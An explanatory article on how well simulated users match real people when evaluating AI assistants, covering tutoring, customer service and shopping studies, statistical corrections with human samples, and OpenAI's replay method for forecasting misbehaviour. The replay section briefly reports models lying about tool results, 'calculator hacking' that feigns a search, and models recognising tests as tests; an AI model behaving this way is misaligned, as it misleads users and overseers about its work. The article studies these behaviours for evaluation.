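Researchers test how closely simulated users match real ones by giving both the same kinds of task and comparing the results. The comparisons published in 2025 and 2026 cover maths tutoring, document writing, customer service, coding and clothes shopping. Simulators usually differed from people in easily detected ways, but on some tasks they still ranked assistants in roughly the same order as people did.

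### Tutoring and document writing

For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid 107 crowdworkers about $20 an hour to work with nine assistants, ranging from GPT-4o to Microsoft's small Phi-3 models. For each conversation, a worker picked a maths problem or a document to write, talked with a randomly assigned assistant for about seven turns, and rated it from 1 to 10. The workers produced 450 conversations about maths tutoring and 459 about writing documents.

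GPT-4o then took each worker's place, talking to the same assistant about the same problem or topic. A separate GPT-4o rater scored the new conversation, so each simulated rating depends on both the simulated user and the rater.

With only a basic prompt, the simulator averaged 90 words per message in tutoring, while people averaged 16. Dou and colleagues therefore gave it a profile of the person it was playing. GPT-4o wrote the profile from that person's real conversation, describing traits such as how thoroughly they answered questions and how often they asked for explanations. In tutoring, a profile of interaction style alone worked best. It cut the average message to 24 words and raised the rank correlation with people's ratings from 0.61 to 0.77. For documents, a full profile, which also covered writing style and preferences about the document, raised the correlation from 0.55 to 0.70.

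The simulated conversations cost at most 17 cents each, while the human ones cost $5.33 each for tutoring and $6.50 each for documents.

To calculate the correlations of 0.77 and 0.70, Dou and colleagues sorted the conversations into 27 groups, one for each combination of assistant and difficulty level or document type, and averaged the ratings within each group. They also report correlations for single conversations and for the nine assistants' overall averages.

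| Task and simulator | Single conversations | 27 groups | 9 assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring, no profile | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Tutoring, interaction style | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Documents, no profile | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Documents, message length only | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Documents, full profile | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

Averaging can raise a correlation a great deal without any change in the simulator. Suppose that the assistant and the difficulty of the problem account for 30% of the variance in both real and simulated ratings, and the rest is unrelated noise. The correlation over single conversations is then 0.30. Averaging 16 conversations, about the number in each of these groups, divides the variance of the noise by 16, so the correlation becomes

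0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70/16) = 0.87

This is why 0.77 can't be compared with the 0.38 to 0.40 that Naous and colleagues found for their trained simulators on the same data. Their figures are for single conversations, so the closest equivalents are 0.36 for tutoring and 0.33 for documents. Even these are only loosely comparable, because Naous and colleagues' simulators rated the real conversations, while the GPT-4o simulator held new ones, which might go better or worse than the originals.

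Ratings of single conversations are also hard to predict because people's experiences vary so much. Dou and colleagues found 186 pairs of workers who had written about the same topic with the same assistant. In 42% of these pairs, their ratings of the interaction differed by more than one point.

The last column of the table matters most to a developer choosing between assistants. In tutoring, the simulator without a profile ranked the nine assistants almost perfectly, and adding the profile didn't improve the ranking. For documents, every version ranked them poorly, but this is weak evidence about the simulators because people gave seven of the nine assistants average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, so their true order is unclear. The other two were the Phi-3 models, at 7.45 and 5.92. The ordinary correlation, which takes the size of the differences into account, was 0.93 with the full profile,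 because the simulator also rated the worst assistant far below the rest.

The profiles also contain information that a developer testing a new assistant wouldn't have, because GPT-4o extracted each one from the conversation whose rating the researchers were trying to predict. A tutoring profile includes how the user expresses emotions such as frustration or enthusiasm, and a person who got frustrated with a bad tutor might have been calm with a good one. Some of the improvement from 0.61 to 0.77 may therefore come from hints about how the real conversation went. For documents, an instruction about message length did as well as the full profile, which suggests that most of the improvement there came from keeping the simulator from writing too much.

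Some of the remaining error comes from the rater. When GPT-4o rated the real conversations, its group averages correlated with people's at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for documents. When a simulator held the conversations instead, the correlations fell to 0.77 and 0.70, so the simulator added more error for documents than for tutoring.

More humanlike messages did not always come with more accurate ratings. Simulators that combined profiles with length limits wrote the messages most like people's, but other simulators gave ratings that agreed better with people's. A developer who only needs to rank tutors might reasonably accept a simulator whose messages sound less human.

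### Playing a customer

In customer service, the user has to convey exact details, and an assistant can do damage by changing the wrong order. τ-bench tests assistants in this setting with 115 tasks at an online shop and 50 at an airline. Each task gives the simulated user a script, such as one for returning an air purifier. The assistant can look up and change records in a database, and must follow the company's policies. A program then checks whether the database is in the right state and whether the assistant gave the user the required information.

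In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 451 people played the customer, a role usually given to a language model, and GPT-5.2 played the assistant.

The best of the 31 simulators, the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the User-Sim Index. People scored 92.7 in the revised paper and 92.9 in the first version. More capable models were not reliably better simulators, except among OpenAI's models.

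Many of the differences came from the simulators being too helpful. People used three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, while GPT-4o did so in 1%. In the air purifier task, the assistant asked for a name, a postcode and, if available, an order number. The person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and revealed the rest over eight turns. GPT-4o answered in full sentences, explained that it couldn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

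People also objected more bluntly when the assistant made a mistake. In an airline task, one person kept repeating that the assistant had found the wrong reservation. In the same task, GPT-4o apologised, then told the assistant to add three bags to a booking the assistant had just said was for a different trip. An assistant tested only with GPT-4o as the user would rarely have to deal with an annoyed customer, and might get credit for carrying out a request the customer never wanted.

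The assistant completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It completed more with most of the general-purpose simulators, and 77.8% with the most favourable one. The researchers conclude that simulators create an "easy mode". The size of the effect depends on the simulator. *Lost in Simulation* used GPT-4o as the assistant on all the shop tasks, and it succeeded on 67.0% of them when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who changed simulators between two tests could mistake that difference for an improvement in the assistant.

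The assistant did worse with people partly because they were less cooperative, but user mistakes also contributed. *Lost in Simulation* examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and attributed 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulators to the user alone. Some of these mistakes are probably typical of real customers, who do give wrong order numbers. But paid participants can also fail by misreading their script, which real customers don't have. The assistant's success rate with real customers could therefore be higher than 63.6%.

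The program's result also often differed from the participant's judgment. Participants judged that the assistant had succeeded in 71% of the conversations the program failed, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those the program passed. The database check requires one particular outcome, so it can fail an assistant that solved the problem in another acceptable way. The gap between 63.6% and 77.8% is therefore a difference in how often the assistant passed the check, which is only loosely related to whether the customer thought the problem was solved.

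Simulators were also poor at filling in the survey that followed each conversation. The researchers looked closely at GPT-5.1, whose answers were about as accurate as the average model's. When it rated the same conversations as people, it was 1.11 points more generous on a three-point scale about whether the assistant seemed human, and 0.83 points more generous on a five-point scale about whether the customer would use the assistant again. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the assistant had completed the task, so subtracting a fixed amount from every rating would not correct the errors. The assistant may have seemed more robotic to people because the interface showed them its intermediate steps, which some participants found long-winded.

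On 50 of the tasks, the researchers tested whether better instructions would help by telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after mistakes. The share of its messages with polite words fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. However, the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and long dashes became even more common. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the assistant's success rates moved further from its success rates with people. The test covered only one prompt and one model, so other prompts might still work, but asking for several human traits at once was not enough.

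Both studies compared people and simulators using a single assistant. They show that simulators give the wrong success rate, but they can't show whether simulators would rank two assistants in the wrong order. The ranking would change only if some assistants benefited more than others from an easy customer, which might happen if one was especially good at drawing information out of terse customers.

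### Why trained simulators did well on one test and badly on another

Simulators trained on real people's messages scored lower on the τ-bench index than most of the prompted ones. UserLM-8b scored 62.0, about the same as Claude 3 Haiku, an old and inexpensive assistant. HumanLM, which learned to reproduce people's opinions and states of mind, scored 46.9.

Both did much better in a comparison with people who used chatbots for their own purposes. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat. They gave 24 simulators the goals of those conversations and had them talk to an assistant. A language model then described how each real or simulated user had behaved, covering requests, reactions, background information, style, and the purpose of each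 message, but not the topic.

Mehri and colleagues sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters of similar behaviour. To check the clusters, they asked 15 people to pick the odd one out from sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another. The participants chose correctly 87% of the time.

Let P be the share of real users in each cluster, Q the share of simulated users, and M the average of P and Q. The researchers measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

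JS = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

The sums run over the clusters, and the result is zero if the two groups behave identically. Suppose there were only two clusters, terse users and chatty ones. If half of real users but only 10% of simulated users were terse, the divergence would be about 0.10 with natural logarithms.

The table shows some of the results. Lower numbers are closer to real users.

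| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| HumanLM | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 0.423 | 0.608 |

HumanLM nearly matched the best simulator on coding, and UserLM-8b was the best on writing. Both are far smaller than the leading prompted models.

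One possible explanation is that UserLM-8b's training data gave it an unfair advantage. It was trained on WildChat, which Mehri and colleagues warn overlaps with the conversations in their test. They don't raise this concern about HumanLM, so the overlap may not explain both results.

Size doesn't explain the poor scores on τ-bench either. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose assistant slightly smaller than UserLM-8b, scored 69.5 with a prompt alone. CoSER-8B, which was trained to play fictional characters, scored 67.2.

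Some of the difference comes from how the index is calculated. It heavily penalises behaviour that people almost never show, even if the simulated user shows it only rarely, and UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. But the two models also scored below most of the others on the parts of the index that don't count words. Both their survey answers and the assistant's success rates with them were further from the human results than with most prompted models.

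The most likely explanation is that the tasks are different. WildChat users make up the details of their requests, and UserLM-8b learned from summaries that deliberately left those details out. On τ-bench, a customer must follow a long script with exact names, items and conditions. UserLM-8b produced almost twice as many order numbers, email addresses and similar details per message as people did. HumanLM scored only 19.5 for how it presented information, the score a simulator would get if its counts were about nine times too high or too low.

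The τ-bench study came to a similar conclusion. The assistant succeeded less often with the four specialised simulators than with people. The study attributes this to the simulators' limited ability to follow complex role-playing instructions, not to their being realistically difficult customers.

One clear strength of UserLM-8b on τ-bench was its reactions to errors, for which it scored 80.0, compared with 72.4 for GPT-4o. Learning from real users seems to have taught it something about complaining that carried over to a new task. A simulator that combined this with a general-purpose model's ability to follow a script would be more useful for customer service than either model alone. A developer would still have to check it against real customers, because a good result on chat logs is weak evidence that a simulator can play a customer with a script.

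None of the simulators came close to matching real users as well as real users match each other. On coding, the gap between the best simulator and real users was about nine times as large as the gap between two groups of real users, and a simple classifier could tell any simulator's behaviour from people's with at least 91% accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro simulated coding users fairly well when they rejected a proposed solution or asked for an alternative, but it missed terse, businesslike users and produced many enthusiastic, grateful ones, who are rare in the real data.

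Some of this difference may come from the assistant, since the real users talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, while the simulators talked to Qwen3.5-122B, a much newer model. Real people would probably also complain less and thank more if the assistant solved their problem at the first attempt. The comparison between two groups of real users doesn't include this effect, so even a perfect simulator might not have matched real users as closely as the two groups matched each other.

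Using more than one simulator helped a little. When Mehri and colleagues picked Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 at random for each conversation, the gap on coding fell to 0.226, lower than for either model alone. Mixing UserLM-8b with Gemini or GPT-5.4 lowered the gap on writing to 0.401. Many of the other prompted models behaved so similarly that combining them would add little variety. For the same reason, agreement between two of them is weak evidence that a result would hold for people.

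### Reacting to a bad assistant

*ConvApparel* tested whether simulators react realistically to a deliberately bad chatbot. Google Research paid 897 people to shop for clothes in 4,146 conversations with a chatbot. About a fifth of the tasks used the bad chatbot, which misinterpreted keywords, focused on trivial details and searched the catalogue poorly. After each conversation, the shoppers reported how they had felt during each turn. Satisfaction averaged 0.38 with the good chatbot and 0.23 with the bad one, while frustration averaged 0.06 with the good chatbot and 0.16 with the bad one.

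The researchers compared three simulators based on Google's Gemini models. They prompted the first with instructions, including one to quit if it got too annoyed. The second received three similar human conversations to imitate at each turn, and the third was fine-tuned on the human conversations. For the test with the bad chatbot, the second and third had access only to conversations with the good chatbot.

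Both simulators that used human conversations reacted to the bad chatbot much as people had. They showed more frustration, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations. The prompted simulator adapted less realistically. The first two simulators' results are encouraging for developers, who need simulators to test assistants that don't exist yet. But the test covered only one kind of bad assistant, and the change from good to bad was much larger than the usual difference between two versions of a product.

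These simulators were still easy to recognise. A detector trained on human and simulated conversations was right 99% of the time, and a much simpler one that only counted words and word pairs was right 92% of the time. Fine-tuning removed the most obvious signs, however. A detector trained only on the prompted simulator's conversations classified nearly all of the fine-tuned simulator's conversations as human. A developer who relies on an existing detector could therefore conclude that a new simulator is realistic when it has different faults that the detector wasn't trained to spot.

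*ConvApparel* also shows that a shopper's satisfaction is hard to judge from the conversation. A language model's estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with the shoppers' own reports (Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1), and estimates by other people who read the conversations had a correlation of 0.16. But the model's estimates and these readers' estimates had a correlation of 0.58 with each other. A developer who validates simulated ratings against outside annotators may therefore find good agreement even if both are wrong about what the users felt.

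The language model correctly estimated that shoppers were happier on average with the good chatbot, although it exaggerated the difference. The other chatbot was bad enough that averages over many conversations identified the better one, even though the individual estimates were poor.

### Whose behaviour do simulators reproduce?

An average can hide large differences in how closely simulated users match different groups of people. The participants in the main τ-bench study all lived in the United States, and 89% spoke English as their main language. *Lost in Simulation* recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. Each person did four of 18 shop tasks with GPT-4o as the assistant.

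In the United States, the researchers compared white speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Participants identified their own dialect.

| Participants | Success rate (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6 | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4 | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2 | 13.0 |
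| African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0 | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

The calibration error here is the average gap between real and simulated success rates across six levels of difficulty. It was much larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English, mainly because the assistant succeeded less often with them. A simulator that gives one success rate for everybody can't match two groups whose real rates are 11 points apart.

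The difference between the dialect groups remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. It was largest among participants aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although only 22 of them spoke African American Vernacular English. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

In the study, the assistant took the right action with the wrong details, such as exchanging an item for the wrong version, in 39% of tasks with speakers of African American Vernacular English and 25% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English. The assistant could have misunderstood the request, or the participant could have given the wrong details. Dialect and race also went together throughout the sample, so other differences between the groups could have contributed. The study therefore doesn't establish that the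 assistant had trouble understanding the dialect.

Some of the calibration error would have appeared even with a perfect simulator. The researchers sorted the tasks by how often the assistant succeeded in five runs with simulated users, then compared people's results with those same runs. The assistant failed all five runs on the hardest tasks, but it was probably unlucky on some of them. People succeeded on 31% of these tasks, and another five simulated runs might have produced some successes too. When the researchers reran the simulations with an instruction to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level of difficulty. This problem affects every group's calibration error, but it can't explain the difference in success between the dialect groups, which had the same pool of tasks.

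The instruction about politeness made the simulator match some groups better and others worse. Its calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indian participants, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. A developer who adjusted the prompt until the simulator matched an overall average could make it less accurate for a particular group without noticing.

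The researchers also gave the simulator a typical first name and home city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai. This reduced the error by 7.9 points for Indian participants, hardly changed it for Nigerians, and increased it by 8.6 points for Kenyans. The assistant succeeded with 55.6% of the simulated Indians and 47.8% of the simulated Nigerians. The real rates were much closer together, at 46.2% and 43.7%. The simulated rates varied by several points from run to run, so part of the gap between the simulated groups may be chance. The conversations contained no obvious local expressions or cultural references, so a developer reading them would have had little reason to suspect that the name and city could be affecting the results.

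## How is a large evaluation run, and how many human judgments does it still need?

A developer can easily use a simulated user to run thousands of conversations with both assistant A (the current version) and assistant B (its possible replacement). Measuring how far the result is from what people would say is harder and still requires some human judgments.

### A run, step by step

The developer first chooses what the simulated users will want. Logs of real conversations are the best source, because they show how often people ask for each kind of help. The developer samples conversations at random, has a language model write an intent for each, and adds personas in realistic proportions. But the logs come from people who use the current assistant, so they leave out people who gave up on it, for example because it was bad at tax questions.

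The mix of intents can change which model wins. Suppose B wins 60% of coding conversations and 45% of writing conversations. With equal numbers of each, B wins 52.5% overall. If real users have four writing conversations for every coding conversation, B wins only 48%.

A developer can also have a language model invent the intents, which gives variety but not realistic proportions. *Prefer synthetic traffic over LLM-as-a-judge* (Turnbull, 2026) describes testing a search page for a cinema chain's menu this way. One AI agent looks through a record of past searches for untried cases and assigns them to about ten simulated customers, who search, scroll and click. This is a good way to find searches that fail, but it can't show how often real customers would make them. Turnbull also instructs the simulated customers to keep trying until they find something they like, and real customers may be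 less patient.

Each simulated user then talks to both assistants with the same intent and persona, so that neither assistant gets an easier set of tasks. The two conversations diverge after the first answer, and from then on the simulator's habits affect the comparison. For example, a simulated user that volunteers every detail gives an advantage to an assistant that never asks questions.

Some simulated users also lose track of their assigned goals. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) compares six simulators with 351 real sessions in which people built things such as web apps and games with an AI agent. Measures that compared simulated and real users as groups could miss a simulated user who pursued the wrong goal or ignored a constraint, so a developer has to check individual conversations against the assigned goals and constraints. Discarding conversations that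 fail this check can introduce a new bias if simulated users fail it more often with one assistant than with the other.

Next, the simulated user rates each conversation, or a simulated rater compares the two. Either may be biased, for example towards longer answers or whichever answer comes second. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that choosing comparisons more cleverly helps little if this bias is ignored. With 120 comparisons by a Llama judge, the ranking found 50% of the truly best candidates. Choosing the comparisons better raised this to 51%, correcting for the judge's bias alone raised it to 61%, and doing both raised it to 82%.

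The developer then turns the verdicts into a win rate or, with more than two assistants, into Bradley-Terry scores. Mistaken verdicts distort a win rate in a predictable direction, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains. Suppose the simulator picks A in 90% of the cases where a person would, and picks B in only 70% of the cases where a person would. If A's true win rate is 55%, the simulator reports

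0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.63

or 63%. With these error rates, the reported figure is too high whenever the true one is below 75%, and too low whenever it is above 75%.

A ranking of many assistants can also depend on which ones were compared most often. Websites such as Arena don't pair assistants evenly, since they learn more from close contests and want to show visitors good answers. If people's preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, the most frequently compared pairs have too much influence on the scores. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by dividing each comparison's weight by the probability that the platform would choose that pair. In a test on ten models, the pairing policy mostly compared the current top five. Without the correction, intervals that should have contained the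 true difference between two models 90% of the time did so only 40% of the time for the worst-affected pair. With the correction, they did so 88% of the time.

Finally, the developer computes the uncertainty, which should treat each conversation as one observation, not each turn. A user who is annoyed at the second answer will probably still be annoyed at the third. Suppose 1,000 conversations contain five rated answers each, and ratings from the same conversation have a correlation of 0.5. The 5,000 ratings then carry as much information as

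5,000 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 1,667

independent ones. A developer who treated all 5,000 as independent would get a standard error about 40% too small. One remedy is to draw 1,000 conversations at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and recalculate the result. Doing this many times shows how much the result varies. If several conversations share an intent, the program should draw whole intents, because running the same 200 intents fifty times each doesn't show how the assistants would do on others.

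### Correcting the result with a small human sample

A standard error calculated from simulated verdicts says nothing about the simulator's bias. To measure that, the developer can ask people to judge a random sample of the comparisons and see how far the simulator's verdicts differ from theirs. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, and *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) was an early application to evaluating models. The estimate is

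corrected win rate = simulated win rate on the large set + average of (human − simulated) on the human sample

where a verdict counts as 1 if it favours A and 0 if it favours B.

Suppose the simulator picks A in 60% of 10,000 comparisons. In another 400 comparisons, judged by both the simulator and people, the simulator picks A in 61% and people pick A in 55%. The simulator overstates A's win rate by six points, so the corrected win rate is 60 − 6, or 54%.

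The corrected figure's precision depends on how often the simulator and people agree on individual items. If they agree on 90% of the 400, they differ on 40. The six-point gap means that the simulator favoured A in 32 of these and people favoured A in the other eight. The difference between the two verdicts is therefore −1 in 8% of cases, +1 in 2%, and zero in the rest, which gives it a variance of 0.10 − 0.06², or 0.0964. The standard error is

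√(0.24 / 10,000 + 0.0964 / 400) = 0.016

or 1.6 points. The 0.24 is the variance of the simulator's verdicts on the large set, 0.6 × 0.4. Without the simulator, the 400 human verdicts would give 55% with a standard error of 2.5 points, and the developer would need roughly 930 of them to reach 1.6. The simulator alone would give 60% with a standard error of half a point, which is precise but wrong.

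With 75% agreement, the variance of the difference rises to 0.2464 and the standard error to 2.5 points. Adding the 10,000 simulated verdicts now makes the result very slightly less precise than using the 400 human verdicts alone, because the developer has to estimate the simulator's errors, which are now frequent.

*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the simulator a weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (simulated average on the large set − simulated average on the human sample)

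A weight of 1 gives the full correction above, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulator. The best weight depends on how closely the human and simulator verdicts vary together, which the developer can estimate from the 400 cases that have both. With 75% agreement, the best weight is about 0.48, and the estimate becomes 55 + 0.48 × (60 − 61), or 54.5%. Its standard error is 2.2 points, making it as precise as an estimate from about 520 human verdicts alone. With 90% agreement, the best weight is 0.79, and the estimate is as precise as one from about 1,050 human verdicts. With a well-chosen weight and a reasonably large human sample, using the simulator shouldn't make the estimate less precise.

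The correction works only if the sample of human judgments is random, or if the developer accounts for how it was chosen. If people judge only the comparisons that look difficult, the simulator will seem less accurate than it is. The developer also needs a new sample of human judgments for each new assistant, because the simulator's scores may be too high for one assistant and too low for the next.

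Different simulators can share the same error, so they can agree and all be wrong. *Wrong Together* (2026) uses surveys of public opinion from many countries to examine whether agreement among several simulators can replace a human sample. The paper considers sending estimates to people when the simulators disagree strongly, but notes that this rule must itself be checked against human answers.

### How many human verdicts can a simulator save?

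With an unlimited number of simulated verdicts and the best weight, each human verdict does the work of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

human verdicts, where ρ is the correlation between people's and the simulator's verdicts on the same items. Equivalently, as Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, put it, the simulator saves a share ρ² of the human verdicts. A developer can estimate this share from a small pilot before paying for the full sample.

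*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that no other unbiased method can do better when each verdict is a yes or no, the items are a random sample, and the method can't use a model of how verdicts depend on the request. It also proves that ρ² is at most one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the assistant it evaluates. Such a judge can therefore at best halve the number of human labels needed.

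This is because a good assistant makes few mistakes, so the judge's mistakes can easily hide them. Suppose an assistant answers 90 of 100 questions right, and a judge grades 90 of the 100 answers correctly. If the judge catches all ten wrong answers but marks ten right ones wrong, ρ² is 0.44, and each human label is as useful as 1.8 labels without the judge. If it misses five wrong answers and marks five right ones wrong, ρ² is 0.20, and each label is as useful as 1.25.

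Dorner and colleagues also describe ways to get around the factor-of-two limit. If checking an answer is much easier than producing it, the judge can be more accurate than the assistant, and a judge that makes half as many mistakes could cut the number of human labels to a quarter. Judges that give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts also help somewhat, though the limit still holds for them under a similar condition.

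Preferences have no answer key, so the person's verdict takes the place of the right answer and the assistant's win rate takes the place of its accuracy. The proof then guarantees that the saving is at most half only if the simulator agrees with people no more often than the assistant wins. In a close contest, the simulator usually agrees more often than that. For example, if the assistant wins 55% of the time and the simulator agrees with people 75% of the time, the guarantee does not apply.

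The formula with ρ² still applies, however, and its results are just as discouraging in close contests. If people and the simulator each split evenly between A and B overall, and agree on a share a of items, then ρ = 2a − 1. The table shows what this means for a developer with 400 human verdicts and unlimited simulated ones.

| Agreement with individual people (%) | Human verdicts saved (%) | What 400 human verdicts are worth |
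|---|---|---|
| 65 | 9 | 440 |
| 70 | 16 | 476 |
| 75 | 25 | 533 |
| 80 | 36 | 625 |
| 85 | 49 | 784 |
| 90 | 64 | 1,111 |

A simulator has to agree with individual people more than 85% of the time to save more than half of the human verdicts. The best predictors of Arena votes are right about 70% of the time. Reaching 85% may be impossible because people disagree with one another. If those disagreements limit agreement to 80%, even a perfect simulator would save only 36% of the verdicts.

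Experiments give similar figures. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 agreed with experts about 85% of the time, Dorner and colleagues found that the best possible gain came close to a factor of two for some of the six models but reached it for none. Zhou and colleagues saved up to 12.2% of human verdicts with an off-the-shelf judge, and up to 24.8% after fine-tuning the judge on people's comparisons of other models. That doubling is a good argument for training simulated raters on human choices, although at least three quarters of the human verdicts were still necessary.

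The saving is smaller still for whole conversations. If people only judge transcripts that a simulated user produced, the correction removes the simulated rater's bias but not the simulated user's. Removing both biases requires people to hold their own conversations. In SimulatorArena, ratings of simulated tutoring conversations had a correlation of 0.36 with people's ratings of their own conversations on the same problems. Squaring this gives a saving of about 13%. With 10,000 simulated conversations, 400 human ones would give an average as precise as about 457 human conversations alone. At SimulatorArena's prices, the extra 57 would have cost about $300, while the simulated conversations could cost up to $1,700, so a developer who only wanted a more precise average would do better to pay for more human conversations.

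Ranking many models takes even more human judgments, because more pairs are closely matched. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (2024) combines human and simulated comparisons to give each model a set of possible ranks instead of a single one. These sets can be very wide. Sargent and colleagues note that in October 2026 the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard could have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th.

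In their own test, Sargent and colleagues combined 10,000 comparisons by a reward model, which stood in for users, with automated verdicts on 30,000 more requests. The share of trials in which they could establish which of ten models was best rose from 52% to 74%. Because the users were simulated, this shows that the statistics work but not how much a developer would save with real people. They also proved that when preferences are noisy, a platform loses precision about any pair of models if it lets the share of human comparisons for that pair shrink towards zero, however well the automated judge predicts preferences.

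### Replaying real conversations

A developer can avoid simulating the user by reusing what real users wrote. In June 2026, OpenAI described one such method, Deployment Simulation, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues). It takes a real conversation with an earlier model, cuts it off after one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next answer. An automated judge then checks the answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about what a tool returned. The share of answers with each kind of misbehaviour is a forecast of how often it will occur after release. Once the model is in use, the same judge checks real conversations to test the forecast.

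The study analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, including conversations used to check the forecasts. OpenAI compared the method with its usual "challenging prompts", which it selects because they made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). For GPT-5.4 alone, replay was right in all four cases and the challenging prompts in two. Three of the challenging prompts' six failures concerned extremism, where no model produced a violation on those prompts, so they couldn't predict a change in either direction.

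Replay predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming every rate would stay at its GPT-5.2 level. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product, which better engineering could reduce.

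The main advantage of replay is that it uses real requests, with their actual mix of topics, missing details and odd phrasing. The developer doesn't have to invent intents or personas, or worry that a simulated user is too polite. Models are also less likely to recognise replayed conversations as tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, almost the same as the 5.4% for real ones. For OpenAI's traditional tests, the figure was at least 98.9%.

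Sessions in which an assistant uses tools are harder to replay, because the files and websites it used may have changed, and an unreleased model could do damage if it acted on live systems. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses in coding sessions. With a basic imitation, a model trying to tell real sessions from replayed ones mistook the replayed session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, when the imitating model could also consult the original session, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

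Replay can't show how the user would respond to the new answer. Suppose someone asks for a cover letter, and the old assistant writes one straight away, but the new assistant first asks what the job is. Replay records the new assistant's question, but it can't show whether the user would answer it and get a better letter, or lose patience and leave. The next message in the log doesn't help, because the user wrote it in response to the old assistant's letter. Any earlier answers in the conversation also came from the old assistant, so the new one never has to deal with the consequences of its own mistakes.

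Williams and colleagues found that simulating further turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. That is reassuring for misbehaviour that a judge can spot in a single answer, but it is weak evidence about satisfaction, which may depend on whether the assistant eventually solves the problem.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports safety tests that use both replayed conversations and longer conversations with simulated users. The simulated conversations cover mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Harm in these areas may emerge only over a long exchange, so the simulated user has to react to what the assistant says. These simulated users are deliberately adversarial, so the results don't estimate how often harm would occur in ordinary use.

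Replay also depends on having the right logs. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 public WildChat conversations for each model. The predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. That may be good enough for an outside researcher looking for large problems. Neither source is likely to reveal a failure that happens once in ten million conversations, and old logs can't contain requests that people will make only after a new feature is released.

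A developer can replay the same 10,000 requests with models A and B, have a simulated rater choose between the answers, and ask people to judge another 400 pairs to correct the simulated rater's estimate. This would give a sound estimate of which next answer people prefer. But if B's advantage is that it recovers better after misunderstanding someone, the comparison will measure little of that advantage, because B never receives the user's reaction to its answer.

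## Do assistants trained with simulated users serve real people better?

Developers also use simulated users to train assistants. Replay covers only the next answer, but a simulated user lets an assistant practise whole conversations, including ones where it misunderstands someone and has to recover.

The training program gives the simulated user an intent, such as getting help with a blog post about learning a language. The simulated user and the assistant then talk until the simulated user leaves or reaches a limit of perhaps five messages. A judge that is also given the intent scores the conversation. The assistant isn't told the intent, so it has to work out what the user wants.

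The program runs several conversations from the same starting point and compares their scores. Suppose five conversations score 5, 6, 7, 7 and 10. The average is 7, so the program adjusts the assistant's weights to make its answers in the best conversation more likely and its answers in the two worst less likely. The simulated user's weights stay the same.

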